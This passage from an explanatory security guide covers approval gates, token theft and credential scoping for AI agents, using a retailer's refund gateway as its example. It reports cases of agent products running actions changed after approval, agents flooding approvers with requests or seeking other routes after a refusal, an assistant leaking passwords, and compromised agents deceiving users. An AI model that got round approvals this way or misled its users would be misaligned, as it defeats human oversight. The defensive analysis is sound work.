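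In their own design, the agent receives only an approval number, and the gateway runs its saved copy of the request. If the agent resends the details and they differ from the saved copy, the gateway refuses. The approver's phone also signs the request's digest, so an auditor can later verify which request the approval covered. Because the phone does not display the request behind the digest, the approver still has to trust that another screen shows it accurately. Binding the approval to the request also cannot detect an intruder who approves the refund through the colleague's stolen session.

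The digest covers the request but not the current state of the order. If another employee refunds the machine while the approval is pending, the digest still matches, so a version precondition has to stop the second refund.

An action that exactly matches its approval can still have effects the approver did not expect. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested a case in which someone approves a command that saves changes to a software project, and the project's automation adds other edited files to the save whenever that command runs. In 9 of 20 runs (45%), Claude Code ran the exact approved command and saved a file that the approval was not meant to cover. Wang designed the case to produce this problem, so 45% is not a typical failure rate. A digest of the command made no significant difference, because the command never changed. The retailer's refund tool carries less of this risk if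 it can do only one thing, whereas a general command line can start other programs.

### Products that ran something other than the approved action

In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) tested whether released products run the same action that a person reviewed and approved. The term covers two kinds of mismatch between the reviewed action and the one that runs. In the first, the approval screen omits or misstates part of the action. In the second, the screen is accurate, but someone changes the pending action after approval and the product runs the changed version.

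In two of the products, an approver saw a mock transfer of 20 units to an approved supplier, but the product then ran a transfer of 2,000 units to a different destination. A third product showed only part of a command. Kumar also checked that each product refused the harmful action without an approval and ran the original action when nobody changed it. These checks matter because a product that runs anything without approval has a different fault.

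| Product | Versions tested | What happened | What prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agno AgentOS, a platform for running agents | Seven releases from 2.5.6 to 3.0.9 | Ran an action that changed after approval | Comparing the action again before it ran, using a check that Kumar added |
| LangGraph Agent Server, also for running agents | Twelve releases from 0.7.5 to 0.14.0 | Ran a changed action if its settings let someone other than the approver edit it | Settings that forbid such edits |
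| OpenClaw, an open-source agent | 2026.2.23 and 2026.2.24 | The earlier version showed an incomplete command and ran all of it | A check of the complete command, added in 2026.2.24 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents | 0.22.0 and 0.22.2 | Refused the changed action | A built-in comparison with the approved call |

The OpenAI toolkit saves a paused task and resumes it later, as Agno and LangGraph do. It passed because it kept a record of the exact call the person approved. Kumar tested LangGraph with in-memory storage, not with the production database setup.

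Kumar chose these products to compare different designs, so the results cannot be used to estimate how common the fault is. A script did the approving, so the tests also did not measure whether people would notice an incomplete command. All the tests used local copies and harmless actions.

By 10 September 2026, Kumar had found no Agno release that fixed the fault. The next month, Kodathala and colleagues reported the same fault in versions 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the latest they tested. They also examined approvals in other tools for building agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could test, three kept the approved action fixed, four let it change, and one resisted changes through its normal interface but not through its stored data. These results are for the tools' standard features, and a careful development team can close several of the gaps. The retailer should test its own system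 by approving one refund, changing each field in turn, and checking what reaches the payment system.

### Using an approval only once

The gateway can still pay the employee twice when the approval matches the request exactly. Suppose the agent submits the approved refund twice at the same moment, and two copies of the gateway handle one request each. Each copy looks up approval A-604, finds it unused and sends $900.

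To prevent this, all copies of the gateway need to share one record, and they must check it and mark it as used in a single step:

```
UPDATE approvals
SET used = true
WHERE id = 'A-604'
  AND digest = '7c41...e9b2'
  AND used = false
  AND expires_at > now()
```

As with a version precondition, only one copy can change the row, so only one sends the refund.

He and Yu tested whether permissions could be used only once in KedgeFlow, the gateway that releases only the exact request a grant covers. Each grant refers to a single-use permission, and replacing the grant does not create a second one. Simultaneous requests competed for the same permissions in groups of 32 or 128, and across 6,560 attempts, each of the 82 permissions allowed exactly one success. When 32 identical calls reached the gateway together, the target changed once.

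KedgeFlow marks a permission as used before it contacts the target, so the permission stays used even if the reply is lost. At the retailer, the gateway could still retry the same refund with its idempotency key, but a separate refund would need a new approval.

The record of used approvals should also be separate from the agent's saved state. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, an approval worked a second time after they restored an earlier saved state, because the approval had no expiry time or single-use number.

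The KedgeFlow tests ran on one computer, with three copies of the shared database and a mock target that applied the changes. They did not cover crashes or a real production system. He and Yu's gateway does not detect when two separate approvals are for the same refund, so the retailer still needs its running total for each order.

Two approvals can also be reasonable individually but harmful together. In an example from the paper, a service has three servers and needs two. One person approves taking the first out of use and another approves taking out the second. Both requests match their approvals exactly, but together they leave only one server running. Binding makes the gateway carry out a decision faithfully, even a bad one. This is also why KedgeFlow made a harmful change under a permissive policy.

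### How carefully people review requests

In manual mode, Claude Code asks users to approve commands before it runs them. This was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began switching new sessions to an automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the manual prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless.

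Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The 13.6% figure may not apply elsewhere, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a company's staff. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, the decline over a session is a concern for any company that plans to send its approvers dozens of requests a day.

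In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day, including seven that went beyond the user's request. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of those seven actions. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

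People are also poor at noticing when an agent misleads them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants use compromised agents for realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. The participants were using the agents' work, not reviewing approval requests, so the result applies more to the requester than to the approver. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user and take little effort to check.

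Some people stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 damage reports involved automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that continued approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

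None of these studies tested a company's approvers on their colleagues' payments. Approvers whose names go on record may be more careful than volunteers, but they may also be busier.

### Many approvals or tight limits

A person who reviews every consequential step can catch mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for. PocketOS might have kept its database if someone had needed to approve the deletion. Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful with the rest. In Yan's study, one group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions (39.6%), compared with 59.6% for people who reviewed everything. The group that set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

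The argument for fewer approvals starts with time. If the retailer's agents make 2,000 writes a day and each review takes 33 seconds, as with the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewing everything is impractical:

2,000 × 33 seconds ≈ 18 hours of reviewing a day

If only 3% of the writes are refunds above $500, there are 60 to review:

60 × 33 seconds = 33 minutes

With a short queue, approvers also have time to check whether the customer returned the espresso machine. Refunds that nobody reviews still have to pass the gateway's other checks, and each can cost at most $500, a limit that works equally well however many refunds there are.

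The damage an action could do without review is therefore a better guide to whether it needs approval than how important it seems. The retailer can allow small refunds without review, up to a daily cap. Deleting a production database has no comparable limit on the damage, so a person should approve it every time, even if backups exist. The company should set these rules itself, because Yan's participants seldom committed to a firm rule when they could choose "ask".

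An automated reviewer can check the actions in between. Anthropic's check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic showed the testers. The testers refused only six of the commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The check does worse on subtler cases. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

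Hossain and colleagues tested an automated check that tracks where data came from. In 120 attack runs, it reduced the unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 52 to 6, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 of 120. When parts of the record were missing, blocking every uncertain case cut completion to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending those cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. Approvers then get fewer requests, and their judgement is useful for the ones they get.

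People may also pay more attention to a whole plan than to single steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. A plan such as "refund the customers affected by the faulty batch" doesn't specify the exact orders and amounts, so the gateway would still have to check each refund against a fixed list and a total.

The gateway also has to keep an agent from wearing down an approver with repeated requests. In five of the tools that Kodathala and colleagues examined, a single model response could create 20 pending approval requests, and none of the seven tools they could measure limited the number. Their own gateway allows one pending request per session, merges duplicates and blocks a requester after three refusals. In simulations, these limits reduced the success rate of flooding from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

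An "allow similar requests" button shortens the queue but makes a careless click more harmful. In the same simulations, it raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved without reading. If the retailer offers such a button, the permission should name the customer and have a maximum total, a maximum number of uses and an expiry time.

Refusals need a clear scope too. After a refusal, an agent may look for another way to reach the same result, which is helpful if the approver objected only to the method. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting people say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. The colleague could choose "wrong amount, ask again" or "no payment for this return", and the second choice would also block store credit.

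The retailer can test its own approvers much as Anthropic's study did, by occasionally adding a refund they should refuse and making sure the gateway never pays it. If approvers approve many of these test refunds, the retailer should lower the limits or shorten the queue before adding another approver.

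## How a stolen session or token passes on the agent's access

The gateway identifies requesters and approvers by their login sessions. If an intruder takes over an employee's session, the gateway treats every request from the intruder as the employee's. This allows the $450 refund to a new card to go out without an approver seeing it.

An intruder can also steal the credentials that programs use to connect to one another. Some of these let the intruder access the payment system without going through the agent or the gateway.

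### What each credential opens

An employee who logs in to a website gets a session cookie. When they connect an agent to another service, such as email, that service issues tokens instead. Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel Context.ai incident means for you* that once the user agrees, Google issues an access token and a refresh token, and the company behind the connected product stores both on its own servers so that it can act for the user later.

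The access token gives access to the service for a short time. When it expires, the program can use the refresh token to get a new one without asking the user again. An API key is simpler, a fixed string that identifies a program to a service. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a proposal for managing machine identities, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write that state-sponsored thieves look for API keys because the keys often give broad and lasting access.

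| Credential | What it opens | How long it typically lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | Whatever the person can do in one web application, including through its agent | Hours to weeks |
| Access token | The operations named in its scopes | Minutes to hours |
| Refresh token | New access tokens with the same scopes | Months, or until someone revokes it |
| API key | Whatever its owner attached to it, sometimes a whole account | Until someone replaces it |

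All four are usually bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, with no further proof.

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The server issues a session cookie only after this check succeeds, then accepts the cookie in place of the check, so someone who copies the cookie never has to log in. Changing the password may not remove them, as Infobae's *Cómo evitar que los hackers roben tu cuenta de IA* (2026) warns, unless the service also ends open sessions.

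OAuth tokens have the same weakness. A program presents them when nobody is there to enter a code, so the service doesn't ask for one. Multi-factor login is still worthwhile because it stops an intruder who has only a password.

### The requester's session

The intruder's request for a $450 refund looks like ordinary support work, so the model has no obvious reason to refuse it. The gateway checks for a current session, a support role and an amount below $500. The request passes because these checks depend on the employee's identity and rights, which are genuine.

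Checks on the order still apply, so the intruder has to name an order that belongs to the customer on the ticket and on which the customer paid at least $450. That may not be difficult, because the agent looks up orders for anyone using the session. A rule that refunds can go only to the card used for the order would stop this refund, whoever asked for it.

Running totals still apply too. Suppose the retailer holds any refund that would take an employee above $2,000 in a day:

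4 × 450 = 1,800, so four refunds go through

5 × 450 = 2,250, so the gateway holds the fifth

The four refunds have to be on different orders to stay within each order's running total. The approver who receives the fifth may notice that something is wrong, but by then the retailer has lost $1,800.

A refund cap does not limit what the intruder can read. They can ask the agent for customers' names, addresses and purchases, and OpenAI notes in its guide that a company cannot always undo a disclosure.

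### An employee's coding agent at OpenAI

In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, took over an OpenAI employee's account and used the employee's coding agent to reach the company's internal code. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that they started from a fault in OpenAI's community forum. A separate misconfiguration in OpenAI's login system then let them into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, including the employee, whose Codex agent was connected to the company's GitHub repositories.

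According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, the researchers found login tokens on the discussion forum's server and were surprised that the tokens also worked on ChatGPT. This gave them access to an agent that could reach source code. They reached the repository less than 72 hours after finding the first fault, had the agent propose a small change to a documentation file, then stopped and reported the problem.

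The researchers say OpenAI did not accept the change. Any reviews and automated tests a company requires on GitHub also apply to changes from a stolen account, but as Plumb points out, they do not limit what the account can read. GitHub's permissions for connected apps cover a whole repository, so a company that keeps all its code in one repository can't use them to hide some of that code from an agent.

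OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of information about private repositories. The company revoked the affected tokens and sessions and reduced what the forum's sign-in tokens could do. Because the researchers avoided sensitive material, the case shows how far the account's access extended but not how much a thief would have taken. Their change also carried their team's name, so it was a poor test of whether a reviewer would spot a harmful edit.

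### The agent's own credential

An intruder who has the agent's credential can use the access it grants without going through the agent. The remaining protection depends on which credential the intruder has.

An intruder who steals the token the harness uses to call the gateway can write tool calls directly, bypassing the system prompt and the model's judgement. The gateway still enforces the $500 limit, compares each refund with the order and holds large refunds for an approver. If the token also names the employee who started the task, the intruder has only that employee's rights.

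The gateway uses a different credential to contact the payment system. An intruder who has that credential can send refunds without going through the gateway. This bypasses the limit, the comparison with the order and the approval rule, leaving only the payment system's own rules. The refund requests appear to come from the gateway, but the governance layer has no record of them. The token that PocketOS's agent found in a file gave the same kind of direct access.

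### The theft from Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to turn conversations with visitors into sales leads. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to the services its customers used, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift stored OAuth tokens for these connections, and in August 2025 an intruder used them to copy data directly from Salesforce.

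Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the company's account, including the findings of the security firm Mandiant. Google's account is by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Together they give this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder enters Salesloft's GitHub account and downloads code |
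| By 8 August | The intruder enters Drift's Amazon cloud systems and takes customers' tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder exports data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The intruder reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removes Drift from its app marketplace |
| 28 August | Google confirms the email access, having revoked the tokens involved |
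| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns, with some connections still switched off |
| 30 September | Mandiant completes its investigation |

Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected by the Salesloft breach (*Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI*, 2025).

Salesforce received valid tokens for Drift, a product its customers had authorised, so the intruder did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce or deceive the chat agent. A better model or stricter instructions in Drift would have made no difference.

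Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruder mainly wanted more credentials. The intruder searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The exports included customer support cases, and people sometimes paste a password or key into a support request. The intruder could therefore get into systems that a customer had never connected to Drift.

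On 20 August, Clari/Salesloft said that the theft had not affected customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. But eight days later, Google advised treating every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security's *The Ongoing Fallout from a Breach at AI Chatbot Maker Salesloft* (2025) reports that the intruder had tokens for hundreds of online services, including Slack, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI.

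At least one customer, the login software company Okta, blocked the intruder, according to Petri's *Why OAuth Blind Spots Keep Putting SaaS Supply Chains at Risk*. Okta accepted connections to its Salesforce account only from known network addresses, so the intruder's token, though valid, did not work from an unknown address.

### The approver's session

An intruder who takes over an approver's session can release refunds that the gateway is holding, but someone has to request a refund first. The intruder can't request a $900 refund and approve it in the same session, because the gateway would trace both steps to the same person.

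The intruder could get around this by posing as a customer. They falsely report a broken espresso machine, an honest employee requests the refund, and the intruder approves it. An intruder who also has a requester's session doesn't need the honest employee. They can use one person's session to request a $900 refund to a new card and another's to approve it. The gateway's records show two people, so the separation-of-duties check passes.

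Approval binding still ensures that only the requested refund goes out, but that is the refund the intruder wants. Choosing approvers at random helps more, as it does against collusion, because most requests then go to someone else, who may reject them and ask the employee about them.

The table compares what is left of the retailer's checks after each theft.

| Check | Requester's session | Agent's token for the gateway | Gateway's payment credential | Approver's session |
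|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and role | Passes | Passes | Intruder avoids it | Passes |
| $500 limit | Applies | Applies | Intruder avoids it | Holds the refund, but the intruder can release it |
| Comparison with the order | Applies | Applies | Intruder avoids it | Applies |
| Requester and approver differ | Applies | Applies | Intruder avoids it | Passes if another account made the request |
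| Payment system's own rules | Apply | Apply | Apply | Apply |

### Why an agent makes the theft worse

An intruder who steals an agent session can access the agent and whatever the user has connected to it, while a stolen session for an ordinary program usually gives access only to that program. Infobae gives the example of Zapier, a service that automates work between programs. A stolen Zapier session gives the intruder standing permission to use the victim's customer records, email and files. The intruder can also set up a task that copies data on a schedule, and that task could keep running after the stolen session ends.

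Such permissions can expose a company that never bought the agent. Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications, traced a break-in it disclosed in April to Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the product let AI agents act in users' other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but the employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

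In March, Context.ai had discovered an intruder in its cloud systems, hired investigators and shut the systems down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably copied users' tokens before the shutdown. The intruder used one of these tokens to take over the employee's work Google account, then reached the employee's Vercel account and, through it, Vercel customers' settings. Some of those settings contained keys and passwords for the customers' own systems.

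Vercel's customers could mark a setting as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back. According to Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem*, there is no evidence that the intruder obtained any sensitive settings. Vercel told affected customers to replace their credentials and closed the incident on 16 October.

Agents also leave secrets in more places, such as logs and transcripts, where attackers can steal them. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes a coding assistant that needed one access token from a configuration file that also held production passwords. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When a copy of the project lacked that file, the assistant read every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords.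 The security company NordLayer found the exposure but did not report a theft.

Intruders who use their own agents leave staff little time to react. Microsoft has observed attackers using the ARTEX tool to find leaked credentials and break into cloud accounts. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in one case the tool went from searching for credentials to stealing data in five minutes. An access token that lasts an hour gives such an intruder far more time than they need.

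Theft through an agent's access can also look like the agent's normal work. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), an opinion article, observes that these attackers read email and files through an OAuth grant, as AI agents do every day. At the retailer, four extra refunds among 2,000 daily writes would hardly stand out, and the log would list them under the employee's name.

Logs based on session cookies are especially ambiguous, because a cookie identifies who logged in but not who controls the browser. Playtech's *Un agent AI creat pentru securitate a încălcat toate regulile de protecție* describes how the security company Token had this problem with an agent that worked inside its users' logged-in browsers. A click by the agent could look identical to a click by the user on the server. Token could add separate records and limits for the agent because it also ran the website.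 A company whose staff use someone else's browser agent does not automatically get those controls.

### Counts of exposed credentials

Many of the available counts come from companies that sell protection. One of them, SOCRadar, searched data that malware had taken from infected computers over 90 days. According to Infobae, it found exposed AI accounts at 482 companies, linked to 1,500 work email addresses. ChatGPT or OpenAI sessions appeared for 358 of the companies, which may reflect how widely employees use ChatGPT, often on personal computers, more than any weakness at OpenAI. The search covered only stolen data that SOCRadar could obtain, and some sessions may have expired before anyone could use them.

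Claude barely appears in the same data, but at the end of August Anthropic confirmed that malware was taking over Claude sessions to use up customers' paid allowances. The company logged out large numbers of users and issued refunds.

Kurtz and Krawiecka cite estimates that machine identities, such as service accounts and API tokens, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, and perhaps by as much as 144 to 1. These ratios indicate roughly how many credentials companies have to protect, but they don't measure how many have been stolen.

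In October 2026, OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, notified 1.4% of the users of its Console service about a breach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. An intruder had entered an old system that OpenCode was shutting down and may have obtained the API keys stored there. Console holds a team's keys for AI models so that individual members never handle them, much as the retailer's gateway holds the payment credential. This keeps the keys off employees' computers, but one break-in can expose the keys of many teams.

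## Limiting what a stolen credential can do

How useful a stolen credential is to an intruder depends on which systems accept it, which actions it allows, how long it lasts and whether it works without a second secret. The retailer can tighten all four, but most available methods protect tokens used by programs better than an employee's logged-in browser.

### Trading a broad identity for a narrow token

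When an employee logs in, the company's token server can issue a token that identifies them to many systems. If the harness forwards that token to every system the agent calls, a thief who finds it in any one of them can use it in all the others. Token exchange avoids this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program exchanges one token for another that works only for a named system and named operations. Box, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce already used the pattern when the standard came out.

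For the kettle refund, the harness sends the token server the employee's token and a second token that identifies the agent. It asks for permission to issue refunds at the gateway. The token server checks both tokens and the company's policy. The employee's token can itself list which agents may act for the employee. If everything is in order, the server issues a new token, shown here in simplified form:

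```
issued by    (iss):    login.retailer.example
accepted by  (aud):    gateway.retailer.example
person       (sub):    employee 1874
agent        (act):    support agent
permission   (scope):  refunds:create
expires      (exp):    15:10
```

Because the token names both the employee and the agent, the gateway can apply the rights of each and record who did what. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. The alternative is impersonation, in which the token names only the employee and the gateway can't distinguish the agent's requests from the employee's. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in a different field, `client_id`, so the retailer has to make sure its gateway reads the field its token server fills in.

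If one agent passes the task to another, the token can list the earlier agents too. Under the standard, that list is only a record, and servers are to base their decisions only on the person and the current agent. A retailer that wants to refuse refunds from a chain that includes an untrusted agent must therefore have the token server check the chain before issuing the token.

Asking for several things at once can make a token broader than it looks, because each permission applies at each system. Suppose the harness requests one token for reading orders and issuing refunds, valid at both the order database and the gateway:

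2 permissions × 2 systems = 4 combinations

The agent needs only two of these, reading at the database and refunding at the gateway. Two separate tokens would give it exactly that.

The break-in at OpenAI shows why the "accepted by" field matters. If ChatGPT had accepted only tokens issued for ChatGPT, the login tokens from the company's forum would have been useless there.

The token server should also require any program that requests a token exchange to prove its identity. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise, anyone holding a stolen token can exchange it for other tokens.

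The refund token is still not tied to order 48213 or to $120.00. A thief who gets it before 15:10 could request other refunds within the employee's limits. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that, once a service has accepted a request, the token be exchanged for a transaction token that includes details such as the amount. The gateway's internal programs can pass this token to one another instead of the original. An intruder who finds the transaction token in a log cannot use it to start a new refund or raise the amount of the old one.

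### Tying a token to a key

A narrow token still works for whoever holds it. DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, turns it into a sender-constrained token by adding a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe the method, which would work like this at the retailer:

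1. The harness creates the two keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. When it asks the token server for a token, it attaches a proof, a short message that contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
3. The token server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the new token.
4. For every call to the gateway, the harness signs a fresh proof. This one contains the method of the request (POST, for sending a refund), its address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
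5. The gateway checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token. It also checks the other details in the proof, and refuses the call if anything differs.
6. The gateway remembers the unique number for as long as the proof would be valid, and refuses a second call that uses it.

An intruder who copies the token from a log can't complete the fourth step. Copying a proof as well helps them little, because each proof works for only one method and address and should expire within seconds or minutes. The gateway can prevent even that reuse by recording each proof's unique number, but if it runs as several copies, they have to share one record. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always feasible.

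Every server that accepts the token has to make these checks. A server that supports DPoP must refuse the token if it arrives without a proof, but an older server without DPoP support will probably ignore the fingerprint and accept the token from anyone. The retailer could therefore adopt DPoP at its gateway and still have a reporting system that accepts a stolen token.

The private key also has to be stored where the thief can't reach it. At Drift, the intruder took the tokens from cloud systems and would probably have taken any keys stored beside them. Hardware that never releases a key prevents copying, but an intruder who can run code in the harness can still use the hardware to sign proofs while the harness is online.

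That intruder can also prepare proofs dated in the future and use them later from somewhere else. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and takes them home, bypassing the bank's audit controls. A server can prevent this by sending an unpredictable value that each new proof must include. Even if the server doesn't do this, the prepared proofs stop working when the access token expires, because each contains that token's fingerprint.

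### What the proof does not cover

Here are the parts of the kettle refund that matter to DPoP, with shortened values:

```
In the proof
  method:   POST
  address:  https://gateway.retailer.example/refunds
  time:     15:02:10
  number:   e1j3...
  token:    fUHy...

In the body of the request, outside the proof
  order:    48213
  amount:   120.00 USD
```

If the amount changes to $450.00, the proof still matches. The proof also leaves out anything after a question mark in the address, so moving the amount there would not protect it. Fett and colleagues deliberately kept the proof small, partly because software that relays a web request can change it in harmless ways that would invalidate a signature covering more of the request.

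Encryption normally protects the request body in transit. But many companies route requests through a proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts them, and an intruder who controls that proxy could change the amount and forward the original proof. Checking the unique number wouldn't catch the change, because the gateway hasn't received that number before.

Kasselman and colleagues also describe HTTP Message Signatures, which can cover more of the request. The version for programs that call one another requires a signature over a digest of the body, so an amount changed after signing would no longer match the digest. The signature shows only that the harness sent that amount. If an intruder types a request for $450 into an employee's session, the harness signs it like any other. The gateway still has to compare the amount with the order and the limit, and with the exact approved request if the refund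 needed approval.

### Credentials for a single task

The Agent Access Model, which Silverlock published for Cloudflare in August 2026, ties each credential to a task. When a task starts, an identity broker issues a credential that identifies the agent, the task and whoever the agent is acting for. The credential expires no later than the end of the task, and it works only with a key that the harness holds and the model never receives.

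Silverlock's example is an agent that reconciles a company's accounts each night. Its task lasts at most ten minutes. It may collect one report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a fixed type of summary to the finance team's channel. A thief with the agent's credential and its key could not browse the rest of the database or message anyone else.

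The harness can renew the credential while the task is running, but it checks the original limits again each time and can't extend the task's maximum time. An agent that needs more access has to wait for someone to authorise a new task.

A system can also remove an agent's permissions during a task. In the example, the processor's report contains protected data, so the system closes the agent's connections to the processor and the support desk before it releases the report to the model. At the retailer, opening a customer's record could remove the agent's ability to send email outside the company. An intruder in the employee's session could then no longer use the agent to email customer records out, but could still read them on the screen.

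The paper presents a design but reports no measurements of how well it works. Token exchange and DPoP supply some parts of the design, but neither standard defines what a task is or how its permissions should shrink. A company has to write and maintain those rules. Silverlock suggests starting with one agent with a limited job and replacing its permanent key with a short-lived credential.

### Keeping lasting keys in a broker

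Some systems accept only a long-lived API key. Kasselman and colleagues consider these keys unsuitable for agents because they don't identify the caller, work for anyone who has them and are hard to replace. Where a company can't avoid them, OpenAI advises keeping them in a credential manager, outside the text that the model reads. This service, often called a credential broker, issues short-lived tokens in their place. It can also make the call itself, as the retailer's gateway does with the payment system.

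*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) argues against handing keys to each program because a secret that people have to copy to where software runs will eventually end up somewhere it should not be. PocketOS's agent found the token it used in a file unrelated to its task. With a broker, that file need not have contained a token, and an agent working in staging would have had to ask for access to production.

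A broker protects a key from the model and from anyone who reads the model's logs. It offers less protection against an intruder who controls the harness, because that intruder can request tokens as the harness does. The broker is also a valuable target, as the OpenCode breach showed.

### Where the standards stand

Token exchange and DPoP are published standards, but the guidance on combining them for agents, including the successor to the paper by Kasselman and colleagues, is still in draft. Hardt's AAuth is at an earlier stage, as the draft dated 25 September 2026 is still an individual proposal that no working group has adopted.

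AAuth would give every agent its own signing key, which any service could check without registering the agent first. That would suit an agent that connects to new services as it works. Silverlock thinks AAuth could provide part of the Agent Access Model, but deliberately avoids depending on any one protocol. The retailer can likewise require short-lived, narrow and sender-constrained tokens from its suppliers without insisting on a particular draft protocol.

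Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Under its July 2026 revision, an agent's software must name the tool server it wants to use when it requests a token, and that server must check that the token was issued for it. The servers that issue tokens must follow OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft update to OAuth 2.0.

The same revision deals with agents that use several login servers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, client software must check which login server sent a response when the response names it, and must not reuse one server's credentials at another. These rules make it harder for a malicious server to collect a login code meant for an honest one. According to Model Context Protocol documentation, the check works only if the software recorded the right server's name beforehand.

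Using MCP does not guarantee these protections. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, notes that authorisation in MCP is optional. It also says that naming the server and checking the token are widely omitted, although since June 2025 MCP has required software that uses its authorisation to name the server. MCP's authorisation rules cover access to a server as a whole. Silverlock notes that they do not define policies for individual tools or arguments, so the gateway must still enforce the $500 limit.

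### How much a short lifetime helps

If a thief steals a token at a random moment in its life, half of that life is left on average:

30-day token: 30 ÷ 2 = 15 days left

10-minute token: 10 ÷ 2 = 5 minutes left

The shorter token gives the thief 4,320 times less time, but it does not reduce the loss by the same factor. Suppose the thief can send four refunds of $450 a day before reaching the retailer's daily cap for that employee. With the 30-day token, the expected loss is:

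15 days × $1,800 = $27,000

With the 10-minute token, a thief could still use software to send all four refunds in the five minutes left, for a loss of $1,800. The short lifetime prevents theft on later days, and the cap limits how much can be stolen on the first day.

A short lifetime helps more if the thief needs time to prepare. For an attack that needs a token to remain valid for five minutes, about as long as the ARTEX attack took, the chance that a randomly stolen one lasts long enough is:

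| Token lifetime | Chance of at least five minutes left |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% |
| 1 hour | 55 ÷ 60 ≈ 92% |
| 30 days | More than 99.9% |

How much a short token lifetime helps depends on when the token is stolen. If an intruder copies last month's logs, every 10-minute token in them has already expired, so short lifetimes help more than they do on average against thefts at random moments. But malware that watches the harness can take each token as soon as it arrives, use it for the full ten minutes and then take the next.

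A stolen refresh token removes most of the benefit of short-lived access tokens, because the thief can use it to get new ones. If the refresh token lasts 90 days, the thief has 45 days on average, however short the access tokens are. OAuth requires a program that has its own credentials to present them when it uses a refresh token. If the program has none, a token server that supports DPoP must tie the refresh token to the program's key. A thief then needs those credentials or that key as well. For a task of a few minutes, the harness can do without a refresh token, and Jones and colleagues expect that token exchange will usually not issue one.

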